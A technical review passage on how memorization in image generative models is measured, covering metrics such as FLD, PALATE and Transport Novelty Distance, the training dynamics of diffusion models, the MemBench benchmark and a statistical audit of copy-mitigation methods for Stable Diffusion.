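Another experiment measured how many training images a model would need to store to beat a well-trained GAN on 32-by-32-pixel ImageNet photographs. The model needed 32 images under the Inception Score and 1,024 under FID. Under a CNN divergence, it needed 32,768 images when the critic was a quarter of full width and more than a million when the critic was full-sized.

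### What the network divergence costs, and whom it favours

One explanation for the GAN's win on CIFAR-10 is that GANs are trained against a discriminator, which does much the same job as the critic, and this GAN used the same type of training objective as the CNN divergence. The GAN scored 12.97 and the replayed training set 14.62. Gulrajani and colleagues also tested two models trained to maximise likelihood or a bound on it, and copying beat both. PixelCNN++, which generates images pixel by pixel, scored 16.17, and a VAE scored 18.11. Selection also favoured the GAN, because the researchers trained 64 versions of it and only ten of each of the other models, then reported the best of each.

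They discuss the possible bias openly. In one earlier study of GANs trained with different objectives, divergences based on those objectives ranked the GANs in largely the same order. This is reassuring for comparisons among GANs, but not for comparisons between GANs and other kinds of model. In another study, two versions of the same model were trained on celebrity photographs, one for likelihood and one against a critic, and each did better on the measure it had trained on.

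A small held-out set also biases the score. CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 test images, so the critic sees each one about 2,500 times and can memorize them too. Even a perfect model would then score above zero, by an unknown amount. To test whether this bias changes the ranking, the researchers trained 64 GANs on 50,000 ImageNet images and scored each against 10,000 held-out images and against 1.29 million. The two sets of scores were strongly correlated. Repeating the measurement 50 times on one GAN gave a standard deviation of only about 0.5% of the mean. However, the result can change with the software or even the driver version, so every study would have to use the same implementation.

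The number of samples is a bigger obstacle today than in 2020, because diffusion models need many steps to produce an image, whereas a GAN needs only one. Jiralerspong and colleagues note that generating 50,000 images with a modern diffusion model often takes hours. At two hours per 50,000, the 25 million images needed for one CNN divergence would take 1,000 hours. The score also can't detect replay of a very large training set. If a model had stored two billion web images, very few would come up twice in 25 million draws.

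### Feature Likelihood Divergence

Feature Likelihood Divergence (FLD), by Jiralerspong and colleagues, needs only about 10,000 samples because it compares them directly with the training set. It brings back the usual check for overfitting, the likelihood of held-out data, for models that provide only samples. There are four steps:

1. Convert the generated, training and held-out images into features, normally with DINOv2.
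2. Place a Gaussian bump on each generated image. The average of all the bumps serves as an estimate of the model's probability distribution.
3. Choose a separate width for each bump so that the training images become as likely as possible.
4. Measure how likely the held-out images are under the result.

In symbols, the estimated density at an image x is

$$p_{\sigma}(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathcal{N}\big(\varphi(x);\, \varphi(g_j),\, \sigma_j^2 I\big)$$

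and the score is

$$\mathrm{FLD} = -\frac{100}{d}\,\log p_{\hat\sigma}(\text{held-out set}) - C$$

Here g_j is one of the m generated images, φ converts an image into d features, and σ_j is the width of the bump on g_j. The hat marks the widths chosen in the third step. The constant C is meant to give a perfect model a score of zero. The researchers estimate it by splitting the training set in two and treating one half as the output of a perfect model. Lower scores are better.

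The penalty for copying comes from the third step. If a generated image lies at distance δ from one training image and far from all the others, the width that makes that training image most likely is δ/√d, where d is the number of features. With 100 features and a distance of 10, the width is 1. If the generated image is a near-copy at distance 0.1, the width falls to 0.01. The bump then covers almost nothing except the copied image, and a held-out image 10 away gets practically no probability from it. Jiralerspong and colleagues prove that the width shrinks at least in proportion to the distance, so an exact copy has a bump of zero width.

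FLD behaved as intended on the two interlocking crescents of points that Meehan and colleagues also used. The samples came from bumps of varying size centered on 2,000 training points. FLD was poor for large bumps, improved as they shrank, and worsened again once the samples nearly coincided with the training points. The Fréchet distance to held-out points stayed low for the copies.

### How much does a copy cost?

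The main test on photographs used CIFAR-10 samples from PFGM++, a close relative of diffusion models. Jiralerspong and colleagues applied the same alteration, such as blurring or cropping, to the samples and to training images, then gradually replaced the samples with the training images. The quality and variety of the batch stayed roughly constant while the share of copies grew. Of the several detectors they compared, only theirs consistently detected the copying under every alteration, although its response was weaker for large ones. C_T missed copies under the largest alterations, and under the others it detected copying only when copies made up a substantial share of the batch. Authenticity moved in the right direction but never indicated overfitting.

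However, in this test they plotted the generalization gap rather than FLD itself. The gap is the FLD computed on training images minus the FLD computed on held-out images. A negative gap means that the training images are more likely than the held-out ones, a sign of overfitting. The experiment is good evidence for the gap as a diagnostic, but it doesn't show how much FLD changes when a model copies.

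Dziarmaga, Kądziołka and colleagues (2025), in *PALATE*, tested the headline FLD score by mixing training images into the output of models for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. FLD stayed nearly flat until almost all the images were copies, then rose abruptly. *PALATE* promotes a rival score, but its result agrees with the FLD paper's own findings. When Jiralerspong and colleagues varied blur, repetition and copying in pairs, blur affected FLD most and copying least, except that a batch made entirely of copies got a very high score.

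This is probably because, in the formula, a bump of zero width contributes nothing to the likelihood of held-out images, so a copy lowers the likelihood about as much as leaving out that sample would. If half of 10,000 samples are copies, the other 5,000 still cover the held-out images fairly well. The likelihood collapses only when few new samples remain.

Jiralerspong and colleagues defend the ordering by arguing that poor images are useless however new they are, whereas a user can delete duplicates from a model that sometimes copies and keep the new images. That is reasonable for someone who wants a supply of pictures, but not for a hospital, where a single reproduced scan can breach privacy however good the other scans are.

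FLD also measures diversity only partly. It improved when the researchers included more CIFAR-10 classes in a batch and worsened when they filled the batch with near-duplicates. But Dziarmaga and colleagues found that it barely changed when they repeatedly duplicated 1,000 samples of a single class. Their results for the ImageNet model DiT-XL-2 show a larger failure. Strong guidance improved its FLD from 2.56 to 1.43, the best of the 11 ImageNet models. Stein and colleagues had measured the variety within each class for the same two sets of images, using a score that estimates how many different images a group contains. For 100 images of a class, the score averaged 15.9 for real photographs, 14.2 for the ordinary model and 5.6 for the strongly guided one. FLD therefore improved even though strong guidance removed more than half of the variety within classes, while the Fréchet distance with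 DINOv2 features worsened from 79 to 99.

### The gap between training and held-out images

The FLD paper's results for published models include both the score and the gap. The table shows a selection, all computed with DINOv2 features.

| Dataset | Model | FLD | Fréchet distance | Generalization gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LOGAN | 18.94 | 753 | +0.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | BigGAN-Deep | 9.28 | 204 | −0.05 |
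| CIFAR-10 | MHGAN | 8.84 | 231 | −0.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | iDDPM-DDIM | 5.63 | 129 | −0.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | StyleGAN-XL | 5.58 | 109 | −0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | PFGM++ | 4.58 | 80 | −0.35 |
| ImageNet | RQ-Transformer | 11.55 | 213 | −0.53 |
| ImageNet | StyleGAN-XL | 8.46 | 150 | −0.40 |
| ImageNet | Mask-GIT | 6.74 | 144 | −0.63 |
| ImageNet | LDM | 3.41 | 82 | −0.74 |
| ImageNet | DiT-XL-2 | 1.98 | 62 | −0.99 |

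FLD ranks the models in much the same order as the Fréchet distance, with a few exceptions such as MHGAN and BigGAN-Deep. On both datasets, the model with the best FLD also has the most negative gap, which makes it the most overfitted by the paper's own measure. Jiralerspong and colleagues call the overfitting on CIFAR-10 benign because the held-out score is still good.

Before FLD took its present form, Stein and colleagues tested another diagnostic from the same method, the share of overfitted Gaussians. This is the share of generated images whose Gaussians give training images a higher likelihood than held-out ones. On their mixture of five Gaussians in a plane, it was 90% for a model that replayed its training points and 60% for a perfect model, so it worked there to some extent. It failed on CIFAR-10. ACGAN, WGAN-GP and ResFlow had some of the highest values, although people easily recognised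 their images as fake and ResFlow was one of the models that copied less. The value for iDDPM-DDIM was close to zero, although about 1.5% of its samples were copies by the calibrated distance.

A count of this kind is unlikely to detect rare copying. If about half of a good model's bumps favour the training set by chance, turning 1% of the samples into copies raises that share by about half a percentage point, which is about one standard deviation of the share among 10,000 samples.

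The gap did better than the count. Across the 13 CIFAR-10 models, Dziarmaga and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.63 between the gap and the memorization ratio, where 1 would mean that both rank the models in the same order. The gap also passed the control that C_T and authenticity had failed, because its pattern across models changed when unseen images replaced the training set.

The gap is harder to interpret on ImageNet. DiT-XL-2's gap there is nearly three times that of PFGM++ on CIFAR-10, but Stein and colleagues found no conclusive pixel-level copies on ImageNet and too little reconstructive memorization to explain so large a gap. Some of the gap may still come from overfitting, since a model can overfit without reproducing any image, but there is also evidence that part of it has other causes.

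Both the gap and the FLD depend heavily on the feature network. With Inception-V3 features, the ImageNet gaps were roughly −1.2 to −2.0, and five of the six models had an FLD close to or below zero, where zero is meant to indicate a perfect model. Jiralerspong and colleagues suspect that this happens because Inception-V3 was itself trained on the ImageNet training images and responds to them differently. DINOv2 may have a milder form of the same problem, because its training data combined common classification datasets with other images. On CIFAR-10, PFGM++ had a gap of −0.35 with DINOv2 and +0.06 with Inception-V3, so the choice of network can change whether a model is judged to overfit.

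Strong guidance also moved DiT-XL-2's gap from −1.02 to −1.42 in the calculations by Dziarmaga and colleagues. It had already pushed C_T far below zero, probably because it made the samples more typical. Across the ImageNet models, the gap and C_T had a rank correlation of 0.95. A simple control would be to compute the gap for a batch of unseen real photographs, treating them as if they were generated. If that gap were also strongly negative, the cause would lie in the features or in differences between the training and held-out photographs.

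### A score for crystals that rewards keeping a distance

Hagemann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Transport Novelty Distance*, propose a joint score for models that design crystalline materials. Their score uses optimal transport, which pairs the items of one set with those of another so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible. They pair generated crystals with training crystals, using features from a network trained to give the same crystal similar features when it is rotated, shifted or described by a larger repeating unit. Each pair at distance x then incurs a cost:

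$$\omega(x) = \begin{cases} M(\tau - x) & \text{if } x < \tau \\ x - \tau & \text{if } x \ge \tau \end{cases}$$

The score is the average cost, and lower is better. The cost counts as memorization when a crystal's distance from its partner is below the threshold τ, and as poor quality when it is above. The constant M sets how heavily copying is penalized. With τ = 1 and M = 5, the cost is 5 for an exact copy, 2 for a crystal at distance 3 from its partner, and 0 for a crystal at distance 1.

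A model that replays the training set receives the full memorization penalty for every crystal. A model that outputs only a few training crystals is penalized both for memorization and for distance, because each training crystal can be matched with only its share of the samples and the rest must be matched with distant crystals. The researchers set τ to the distance that best reproduces the ratio rule's classifications. They set M by splitting the training set in two and choosing the value for which τ would be optimal if one half were the generated set.

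They tested the score by treating held-out crystals as generated ones and corrupting them. The score rose almost linearly as they replaced held-out crystals with training crystals. It also rose when they distorted the crystal lattice or swapped atoms at random, and it didn't change when they described the same crystals with larger repeating units. Small random shifts in the atoms' positions lowered it slightly at first, because the memorization part of the score fell faster than the quality part rose.

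The formula gives its ideal score to samples at distance τ from their training partners, rather than to samples on the true distribution. A program that altered every training crystal by exactly τ could therefore get the ideal score of zero, while the held-out crystals, which are real and new, scored 0.57. Hagemann and colleagues acknowledge that a generator could game the score and advise against using it as a training objective. But developers also choose among models by their benchmark results, which can favour the same behaviour even if no one trains on the score.

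A model may already have scored well through near-copying. Hagemann and colleagues scored 10,000 crystals from each of six published models. ADiT scored best, ahead of the held-out real crystals, and MatterGen came close behind them. No model should beat fresh real data in such a comparison. Hagemann and colleagues suspect that ADiT memorizes crystals without reproducing them exactly, which the score does not penalise heavily, noting that its samples cover the data well but have low novelty. For all the models, the quality part of the score outweighed the memorization part. They also warn that the features may not capture whether a crystal would be stable.

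### PALATE and the problem of a partial training set

PALATE, the score that Dziarmaga and colleagues propose, measures the distance from a batch of samples to a set of training images and to an equally large held-out set. The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy, computed with features from DINOv3, the successor of DINOv2. The memorization part is

$$\mathrm{PALATE} = \frac{D_{\text{test}}}{D_{\text{test}} + D_{\text{train}}}$$

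where D_test and D_train are the distances to the held-out and training images. The value is 0.5 when the samples are equally close to both, and it approaches 1 when they coincide with the training images. The combined score is half the PALATE value plus half of a quality score, which is the distance to held-out images rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Lower is better.

The validation mostly concerns image quality. On the 13 CIFAR-10 models, the combined score had a rank correlation of 0.98 with how often people mistook the images for real ones. The PALATE value alone had a correlation of 0.65 with the memorization ratio, about the same as the FLD gap's 0.63. The researchers did not compute memorization ratios on ImageNet. They also report that their score stabilizes with fewer samples than FLD and runs faster above 10,000 images, and that FLD ran out of memory at 30,000 images on their graphics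 card.

The memorization part of the combined score has almost no effect on the ranking. PALATE values for the CIFAR-10 models ranged from 0.5000 to 0.5018, so with a weight of one-half they can shift the combined score by at most 0.0009, while the combined scores ranged from 0.261 to 0.393. The combined score did rise smoothly when the researchers mixed training images into a model's output, so it responds to massive copying, but for the copying that real models do, it is in effect a quality score.

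A model that only copies its training images could even get the best score. The researchers use 10,000 training images as the reference, but ImageNet has about 1.3 million. If a model replayed random images from the whole training set, only about 80 of its 10,000 samples would be in the reference. Its PALATE value would be about 0.502, since nearly all its samples would look like new real photographs, and its quality score would be close to perfect. Its combined score would be about 0.25, better than the 0.260 of the best ImageNet model. Meehan and colleagues found the same weakness in the two-sample nearest-neighbour test. FLD also has it when the widths are fitted to a subset of the training images, because a copy of an image outside the subset keeps an ordinary width. Comparing the samples with the whole training set would remove the problem but would take much more computation.

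### What one number hides

Any score that combines quality and copying fixes the weight of one against the other. In the crystal score this weight is M, in PALATE it is one-half, and in FLD it follows from the likelihood formula, so a user can't adjust it. For example, on CIFAR-10, StyleGAN-XL and iDDPM-DDIM have almost the same FLD, 5.58 and 5.63, and people in the study by Stein and colleagues mistook their images for real ones equally often. But about 0.7% of StyleGAN-XL's samples were copies by the calibrated distance, against 1.5% for iDDPM-DDIM. These ratios depend on a hand-tuned cut-off, so the difference is approximate, but it would matter to a buyer worried about copyright, and the FLD scores don't show it.

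Across all 13 models, Dziarmaga and colleagues found that FLD and their own combined score both tended to be better for models that copied more. They expected this, because both scores use memorization only to refine a measure of quality, and the models that generate the most realistic images on CIFAR-10 also copy the most.

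## What is learned when quality and copying are scored side by side?

Reporting quality and copying as separate numbers leaves readers to decide how much quality they would give up to avoid a copy. Measuring both at many points in training, or at several strengths of a countermeasure, shows how much quality is lost with each reduction in copying, which a single pair of numbers for one model can't show. During training, copying can sometimes be reduced without losing any quality, because good samples often appear long before copies do. In finished text-to-image models, countermeasures almost always lower quality, and how well they seem to work depends on how copies are counted.

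### Why perfect training would only copy

A diffusion model's training task is to estimate the clean image behind a noisy one, and Gu and colleagues give its exact solution for a finite training set. For a noisy image z, the best possible estimate is a weighted average of the training images x₁ to x_N:

$$\hat{x}(z) = \frac{\sum_n w_n x_n}{\sum_n w_n}, \qquad w_n = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert \alpha_t x_n - z\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\right)$$

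Here σ_t is the amount of noise at step t, and α_t is the factor by which the process has shrunk the original image. Suppose z is at distance 10 from one training image and 11 from another. If σ_t is 10, the two images get weights of 53% and 47%, so the estimate is a blend. If σ_t is 1, the nearer image gets 99.997%. Generation ends at very low noise, where the estimate is the nearest training image, so a model that solved its training task perfectly would output only copies. Diffusion models produce new images only because they don't learn this solution exactly.

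How far they fall short depends on the size of the training set, the network and the length of training. Gu and colleagues trained models on subsets of CIFAR-10 and counted copies with the ratio rule. At the usual training length, the share of copies was close to zero with 10,000 or more images and noticeable with 5,000 or fewer. After ten times as much training, more than 90% of the samples from a model trained on 1,000 images were copies, but the share was still far lower for a model trained on 5,000.

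They then estimated the largest training set at which 90% of a model's samples are copies. It was about 1,000 images at 32 by 32 pixels, slightly over 4,000 at 16 by 16, and about 8,000 at 8 by 8. Making the network two and a half times wider raised the figure for 32 by 32 images to about 5,000. Adding layers raised it at first and then lowered it.

Random labels had the largest effect on copying. When Gu and colleagues attached meaningless labels to all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, more than 65% of the model's samples were copies, while a model trained without labels produced none. Random labels may split a large training set into small groups, each of which is easy to memorize. Models that copied heavily also had nearly optimal FID.

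### When good samples appear and when copies do

In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on between 128 and 32,768 greyscale face photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. At many points during training, they generated 10,000 images, computed FID against 10,000 unseen faces, and measured the share of copies with the ratio rule.

For a network with 4 million parameters, FID reached its best value after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copies began to appear after about 300 steps per training image. With 1,000 training images, a developer could stop anywhere between step 100,000 and step 300,000 and get good samples without copies. With 10,000 images, this safe period would last until about step 3 million. With fewer than about 330 images, copying would start before FID reached its best value.

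FID stayed flat throughout the safe period, so it did not signal that copying was approaching. But some time before the first copies appeared, the loss on unseen photographs began to rise while the loss on training photographs kept falling. A developer who holds back some images can use this gap as an early warning.

Bonnaire and colleagues found that larger training sets delayed copying in proportion to their size, even when every model had seen each image equally often after a given number of steps. They tested this by using the whole set in every training step. In their other runs, each step used at most 512 images, so a model with 10,000 photographs needed ten times as many steps as a model with 1,000 to see each one equally often, which could have delayed copying by itself.

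Their explanation is that a network first learns the broad, smooth part of the solution, which is nearly the same for any sample of faces. It learns the sharp detail around each training image later, and this takes longer when there are more images. They found the same two stages in a simplified model that they solved mathematically, a two-layer network with Gaussian data. Above a certain training-set size, which depends on the network, the model cannot memorize the set however long it trains.

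Doubling the network's width halved both the time to good samples and the time to copying, so the smallest training set with a safe period stayed about the same. However, the networks had only 1 million to 16 million parameters, and the figure of 300 steps per image applies only to this setup. Most developers train diffusion models with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the size of each update automatically. In tests on synthetic data, models trained with Adam went through the same two stages in far fewer steps.

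### A method judged on three scores

A model can copy some images much earlier than the safe period for the whole training set suggests. Bamberger, Jones and colleagues (2025) show this in *Carré du champ flow matching* with a method designed to reduce copying. The method builds on flow matching, a close relative of diffusion that learns to move random points to the data along simple paths. The exact solution of standard flow matching also places all probability on the training examples.

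The method replaces each training example with a small Gaussian bump that is wide in the directions in which neighbouring examples differ from that example, and narrow in the others. If the training examples lie on a circle, each bump stretches along the circle, so samples fill the gaps between examples without leaving the circle.

The researchers scored the method on copying, the likelihood of held-out data, and sample quality. One test used recordings of walking fruit flies, with each example describing the positions of six legs over 31 frames. With ordinary flow matching, longer training improved quality but increased copying and lowered the held-out likelihood. Adding the same amount of noise in every direction did not improve the combination of scores at any strength, but the shaped noise did. At a given level of quality, the best versions with shaped noise copied less and fitted held-out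 data at least as well.

Copying occurred mostly among the rarer movements. The flies' fast walking is stereotyped and densely represented in the data, while their slow, complex movements are sparse. Ordinary flow matching copied the most isolated examples first. At any point in training, it could be copying slow movements while still generating fast ones imprecisely, so no single stopping point suited all the data.

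Another experiment showed that quality alone can mislead. The researchers generated data on doughnut-shaped surfaces of increasing dimension. Ordinary flow matching always produced samples close to the surface, but in high dimensions it did so by memorizing almost the whole training set. The new method still copied little, but needed many more training examples to match that quality.

On photographs, the new method's advantage depended on the amount of data and training. With fewer than 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, ordinary flow matching eventually memorized every training image, while the new method memorized a few per cent. Late in training, the new method also had better FID and held-out likelihood. Earlier in training, or with more images, the two methods were comparable. With 1,000 celebrity photographs, the new method had a better FID after 1,000 passes through the data (12.7 against 15.6)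 but a worse held-out likelihood. After 5,000 passes it was better on both. The celebrity results do not include a copying score.

### MemBench

Stopping training in time doesn't help with a model already in use. For these models, researchers have proposed mitigation methods, which change how the model generates images to reduce copying. *MemBench* (Hong, Oh and Sung, 2024) is a benchmark for testing these methods. Earlier tests had mostly used a few hundred prompts known to trigger copies, or models deliberately overfitted to a small dataset, and had not checked whether the methods made ordinary images worse.

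MemBench has 3,000 trigger prompts for Stable Diffusion 1 and 1,500 for Stable Diffusion 2. To find them, the researchers searched for prompts with a large gap between the model's noise predictions with and without the prompt, the signal of memorization that Wen and colleagues had identified. The search starts with a sentence of blanks. A program picks a position at random and asks BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, for likely candidates. It then chooses the word w with probability

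$$P(w) = \frac{e^{D(w)/K}}{\sum_{w'} e^{D(w')/K}}$$

where D(w) is the gap for the prompt with that word in place, and K sets how strongly the search favours large gaps. After many such replacements, the program has usually found a prompt with a large gap.

A large gap only suggests memorization, so the researchers checked each candidate. They generated 100 images from the prompt and grouped near-identical ones using SSCD. If a group had at least 20 images, they looked for its source with a reverse image search and confirmed the match by eye. They searched the web because LAION, Stable Diffusion's training set, was no longer accessible. A match on the web does not prove that the picture was in the training data, but a model that produces nearly the same existing picture from at least 20 random starting points has almost certainly learned it from somewhere.

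Some of the benchmark's prompts come from new searches that started from known trigger prompts, including those on Ryan Webster's list, and kept 20 varied prompts for each original. As a result, the 3,000 prompts lead to only 151 different images and the 1,500 prompts to 55, counting pictures with the same layout once. The benchmark therefore covers far fewer cases of memorization than the number of prompts suggests.

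### Similarity, text match and appearance

Hong and colleagues generate ten images for each trigger prompt and use SSCD to measure how similar each one is to the memorized image. They report the highest similarity, the average of the top three, and the share of images with similarity above 0.5. They use the CLIP score to measure how well an image matches its prompt, and an aesthetic score, predicted by another trained network, to measure how attractive it looks. The aesthetic score is necessary because a mitigation method can produce distorted images that resemble no training image and still match the prompt. They also compute both scores for ordinary prompts, using captions from COCO, a standard collection of photographs.

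Most earlier studies only checked whether similarity fell, without saying how far it should fall. Hong and colleagues set a target by entering the trigger prompts into Google's image search. The pictures it returned had a similarity of 0.088 to the memorized images and a CLIP score, which measures text match, of 0.310, so new pictures can fit these prompts well. Unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 has a CLIP score of only 0.273, so a good method should bring similarity down to about 0.088 while keeping the CLIP score at 0.273 or above.

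Two of the four methods tested insert random words or random numbers into the prompt. The third, by Wen and colleagues, adjusts the encoded prompt until the gap between the noise predictions falls below a target. The fourth, by Ren and colleagues, shifts the model's attention away from the words that trigger the copy. The table shows some of the settings.

| Method | Highest similarity of ten | Images above 0.5 | CLIP score | Aesthetic score | CLIP score, ordinary prompts |
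|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.641 | 45.1% | 0.273 | 5.25 | 0.321 |
| Image search (reference) | 0.088 | – | 0.310 | – | – |
| Four random numbers | 0.287 | 8.9% | 0.264 | 5.10 | 0.304 |
| Four random words | 0.282 | 9.4% | 0.264 | 5.15 | 0.306 |
| Attention rescaling, factor 1.1 | 0.283 | 7.1% | 0.260 | 5.17 | 0.313 |
| Adjusted encoding, target 5 | 0.312 | 5.9% | 0.269 | 5.14 | 0.321 |
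| Adjusted encoding, target 4 | 0.259 | 3.5% | 0.268 | 5.13 | 0.321 |
| Adjusted encoding, target 2 | 0.096 | 0.1% | 0.242 | 4.97 | 0.321 |

Methods are easiest to compare at similar levels of copying. Random words, random numbers and attention rescaling all lower the highest similarity to about 0.28. Adjusting the encoding with a target of 4 lowers it further and keeps a better CLIP score than any of them. It also doesn't harm ordinary prompts, probably because most of them already have a small gap and need no adjustment.

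No method meets the target. At the strictest setting, the adjusted encoding reaches a similarity of 0.096, but the CLIP score falls to 0.242. Hong and colleagues warn that a drop of about this size may leave images only marginally related to their prompts, and conclude that existing methods are not good enough for practical use.

MemBench's prompt search may favour Wen and colleagues' method. The search selected prompts with a large gap between the model's noise predictions with and without the prompt, and the method works by shrinking that gap. Prompts that trigger copies without a large gap are unlikely to be in MemBench, and the method would probably do worse on them.

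### How studies in 2026 use it

MemBench is not the only prompt set in use. Asthana and Belagiannis used its 3,000 prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4, but Webster's smaller set for Stable Diffusion 2. Like Wen and colleagues, they adjusted the encoded prompt, but they did so to reduce the signal from their own detector. They ran each method at five settings. For every method, lower similarity to training images came with lower CLIP and aesthetic scores. At the same text match and image quality, their method copied considerably less than those of Wen and colleagues and Ren and colleagues. Its advantage over a slower method by Jeon and colleagues was less clear and depended on the model.

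Other studies still use the older prompts. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (Lian, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested six earlier methods and its own on 500 prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 219 for version 2. Its method weakens the parts of the network through which memorized prompts have an unusually strong influence. Applied to the first four of the network's 16 text-attention layers, it lowered similarity from 0.512 to 0.158 and the CLIP score, which measures text match, from 0.301 to 0.259. Applied to all 16, it lowered similarity by only another 0.09, to 0.069, but the CLIP score fell to 0.174, a second drop twice as large as the first.

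*Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses the same 500 and 219 prompts and plots every setting it recorded for each method. It adds ImageReward, a score from a network trained to predict which images people prefer. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* adds 100 ordinary prompts as controls. It compares each image from the 500 trigger prompts with all 500 memorized images and keeps the highest similarity. This score will generally be higher than the similarity to the intended image alone.

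Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, point out that some of Webster's 500 candidate prompts produce copies only from certain random starting points, and that others produce badly degraded images or copy a different picture from the one listed. Only 86 belong to the strictest category, in which the output nearly duplicates the intended training image every time. To get more cases, they selected 372 prompts from MemBench that copy a single training image and score at least 0.5 from all ten starting points they tried.

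Prompts that cause little copying can make a method look better than it is. Suppose half the prompts in a test have a similarity of 0.9 and the other half have 0.3. A method that lowers the weaker half to 0.05 and leaves the other half unchanged reduces the average from 0.60 to 0.475, although every clear copy remains. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) therefore keeps only prompts with a similarity above 0.7. It also sets a minimum CLIP score, which is 0.254 for exact copies in Stable Diffusion 1.4, and ignores settings that score below it.

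These choices make results hard to compare across studies. For example, unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 has a CLIP score of 0.273 on MemBench and 0.301 in the tests by Lian and colleagues. A minimum score of 0.254 would allow a fall of 7% on MemBench and 16% in Lian and colleagues' tests.

### Testing images one at a time

MemBench counts a generated image as copied if its similarity to the source image is above 0.5. The benchmark does not measure how often an image that the model has not memorized would pass the same test, so the count has no error rate. In an October 2026 audit, Majhi and Bagchi estimated this error rate for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Only 61 of MemBench's source images were still online, with 1,826 prompts that trigger them. They generated one picture per prompt, usually about 21 for each source image, and took the median SSCD similarity to the source.

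They also needed to know how high this median would be for an image the model had not memorized. To estimate this, they used the controls from their permutation test on Stable Diffusion, which were captioned training images that the model had apparently not memorized. They found that two natural ways of using these controls go wrong.

One flawed test for memorization generates images from a caption and checks whether they resemble the caption's source more than random images. They usually will even without memorization, because the caption describes the source. A picture generated from "a red barn in the snow" will look more like the photograph with that caption than like a photograph of a shoe. When Majhi and Bagchi ran this test on 2,365 control images, it classified 596 as memorized. The correct comparison is between a candidate image's similarity to its source and the control images'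 similarity to theirs.

The second mistake is to pool single generations from many control captions and draw 21 at random to simulate one image. Captions differ in how closely they describe their source, so some might typically give a similarity of 0.02 and others 0.10. The median for a single caption can be near either value, but a random draw mixes captions, so its median is nearly always in between. The simulated medians had a standard deviation of 0.016, compared with 0.050 for real medians from single captions. The narrower spread made ordinary images look exceptional, and the test flagged 47 of 61 images as memorized.

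In their final version, they generated 12 images for each of 300 control captions and computed a median for each caption. The P-value of a candidate image is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls with a median at least as high}}{301}$$

Testing 61 images at the 5% level would produce about three false alarms if the model had memorized none of them. Majhi and Bagchi therefore used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the false-discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the selected images. It sorts the P-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k at which the P-value is at most 0.05 × k / 61, and selects every image up to that rank.

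This procedure certified 36 of the 61 images. At rank 36, the limit is 0.0295, so an image's median had to exceed those of at least 293 of the 300 controls. On average, no more than about two of the 36 should be false alarms, but this guarantee does not cover any individual image. As a check, Majhi and Bagchi repeatedly treated 61 of the controls as candidates and the other 239 as controls. The procedure selected at least one image in only 0.01% of 20,000 trials.

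The 36 certified images had a median similarity of 0.455 to their sources, and the other 25 had a median of 0.076. As a group, those 25 scored slightly higher than the controls, so some are probably weak or occasional copies. This fits Kim and No's finding that many listed prompts do not copy reliably.

The audit also takes little compute. Two generations per image certified about as many images as the full set, and 100 control captions gave nearly the same result as 300. It requires the source images, and it can only confirm candidates that someone has already found, so it misses memorized images that nobody has listed.

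### Copies of a layout

The same procedure certified nothing on Stable Diffusion 2, although the model clearly copies. Majhi and Bagchi used the 219 known prompts for this model and recovered 164 source images by matching captions, most of them product photographs from a flooring company. Of 1,576 generated images, 1,184 had a similarity above 0.5 to at least one of the 164 sources, but only 40 had a similarity above 0.5 to the source whose caption matched their prompt. The model had memorized a room that the company had photographed with many different floors.

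When the researchers compared each prompt's images with all 164 sources, 189 of 197 prompts passed the test. This result is less certain than the one for the earlier model because the controls were ordinary captions, and an ordinary caption about flooring might also produce images close to some of the sources.

Hong and colleagues had found the same pattern. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 removed duplicates from its training data by comparing web addresses, which left in pictures that had the same layout but different addresses. For some layouts, the researchers found over 100 versions online. An audit that looks only for one particular picture will miss this kind of copying.

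### A different verdict on mitigation

Majhi and Bagchi then repeated the audit on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the mitigation methods from MemBench. For each method, they regenerated both the candidate and the control images, so that any general change in the model's output would affect both. The table compares the number of certified images with the number flagged under MemBench's rule, which counts an image if at least one generated copy is above 0.5. The last column counts individual generated pictures above 0.5.

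| Method | Images certified (of 61) | Images flagged by the rule (of 61) | Pictures above 0.5 (of 1,811) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 36 | 39 | 447 |
| Four random words | 11 | 22 | 171 |
| Four random numbers | 10 | 22 | 181 |
| Attention rescaling | 6 | 17 | 114 |
| Adjusted encoding, benchmark's target | 0 | 21 | 73 |
| Adjusted encoding, stricter target | 0 | 9 | 21 |

By the rule, most of the methods roughly halve the number of copied images. In the audit, random words and numbers remove about two-thirds of the certified images, attention rescaling removes five-sixths, and adjusting the encoding removes all of them. An image could lose its certificate just by slipping below the cut-off, so the researchers also tested the change in similarity directly. Median similarity fell for all 36 images under every method, typically by 0.26 to 0.43, but barely changed for the controls.

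A model with zero certified images may still be copying. The median of 21 generated pictures is the eleventh value in order, so ten could be perfect copies and the median would still be the similarity of an ordinary picture. With the encoding adjusted to the benchmark's target, 73 of the 1,811 pictures (4%) still had a similarity above 0.5, and they came from 21 different source images.

The rule has the opposite weakness. One copy is enough to flag an image, so the rule flags more images as more pictures are generated. It still flagged those 21 images under the adjusted encoding because typically about 8% of the pictures generated for each were above 0.5. At that rate, the chance of at least one copy is 63% among 12 pictures and 83% among 21.

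Majhi and Bagchi suggest measuring occasional copying, with an error rate, by ranking each image's highest similarity against the highest similarities of the controls, using the same number of pictures for both. On the unmodified model, this method certified 46 images, including most of the nine that only the rule had flagged. Their comparison of mitigation methods uses the median, so it shows which methods stop typical copying but doesn't give a calibrated count of the occasional copies that remain.

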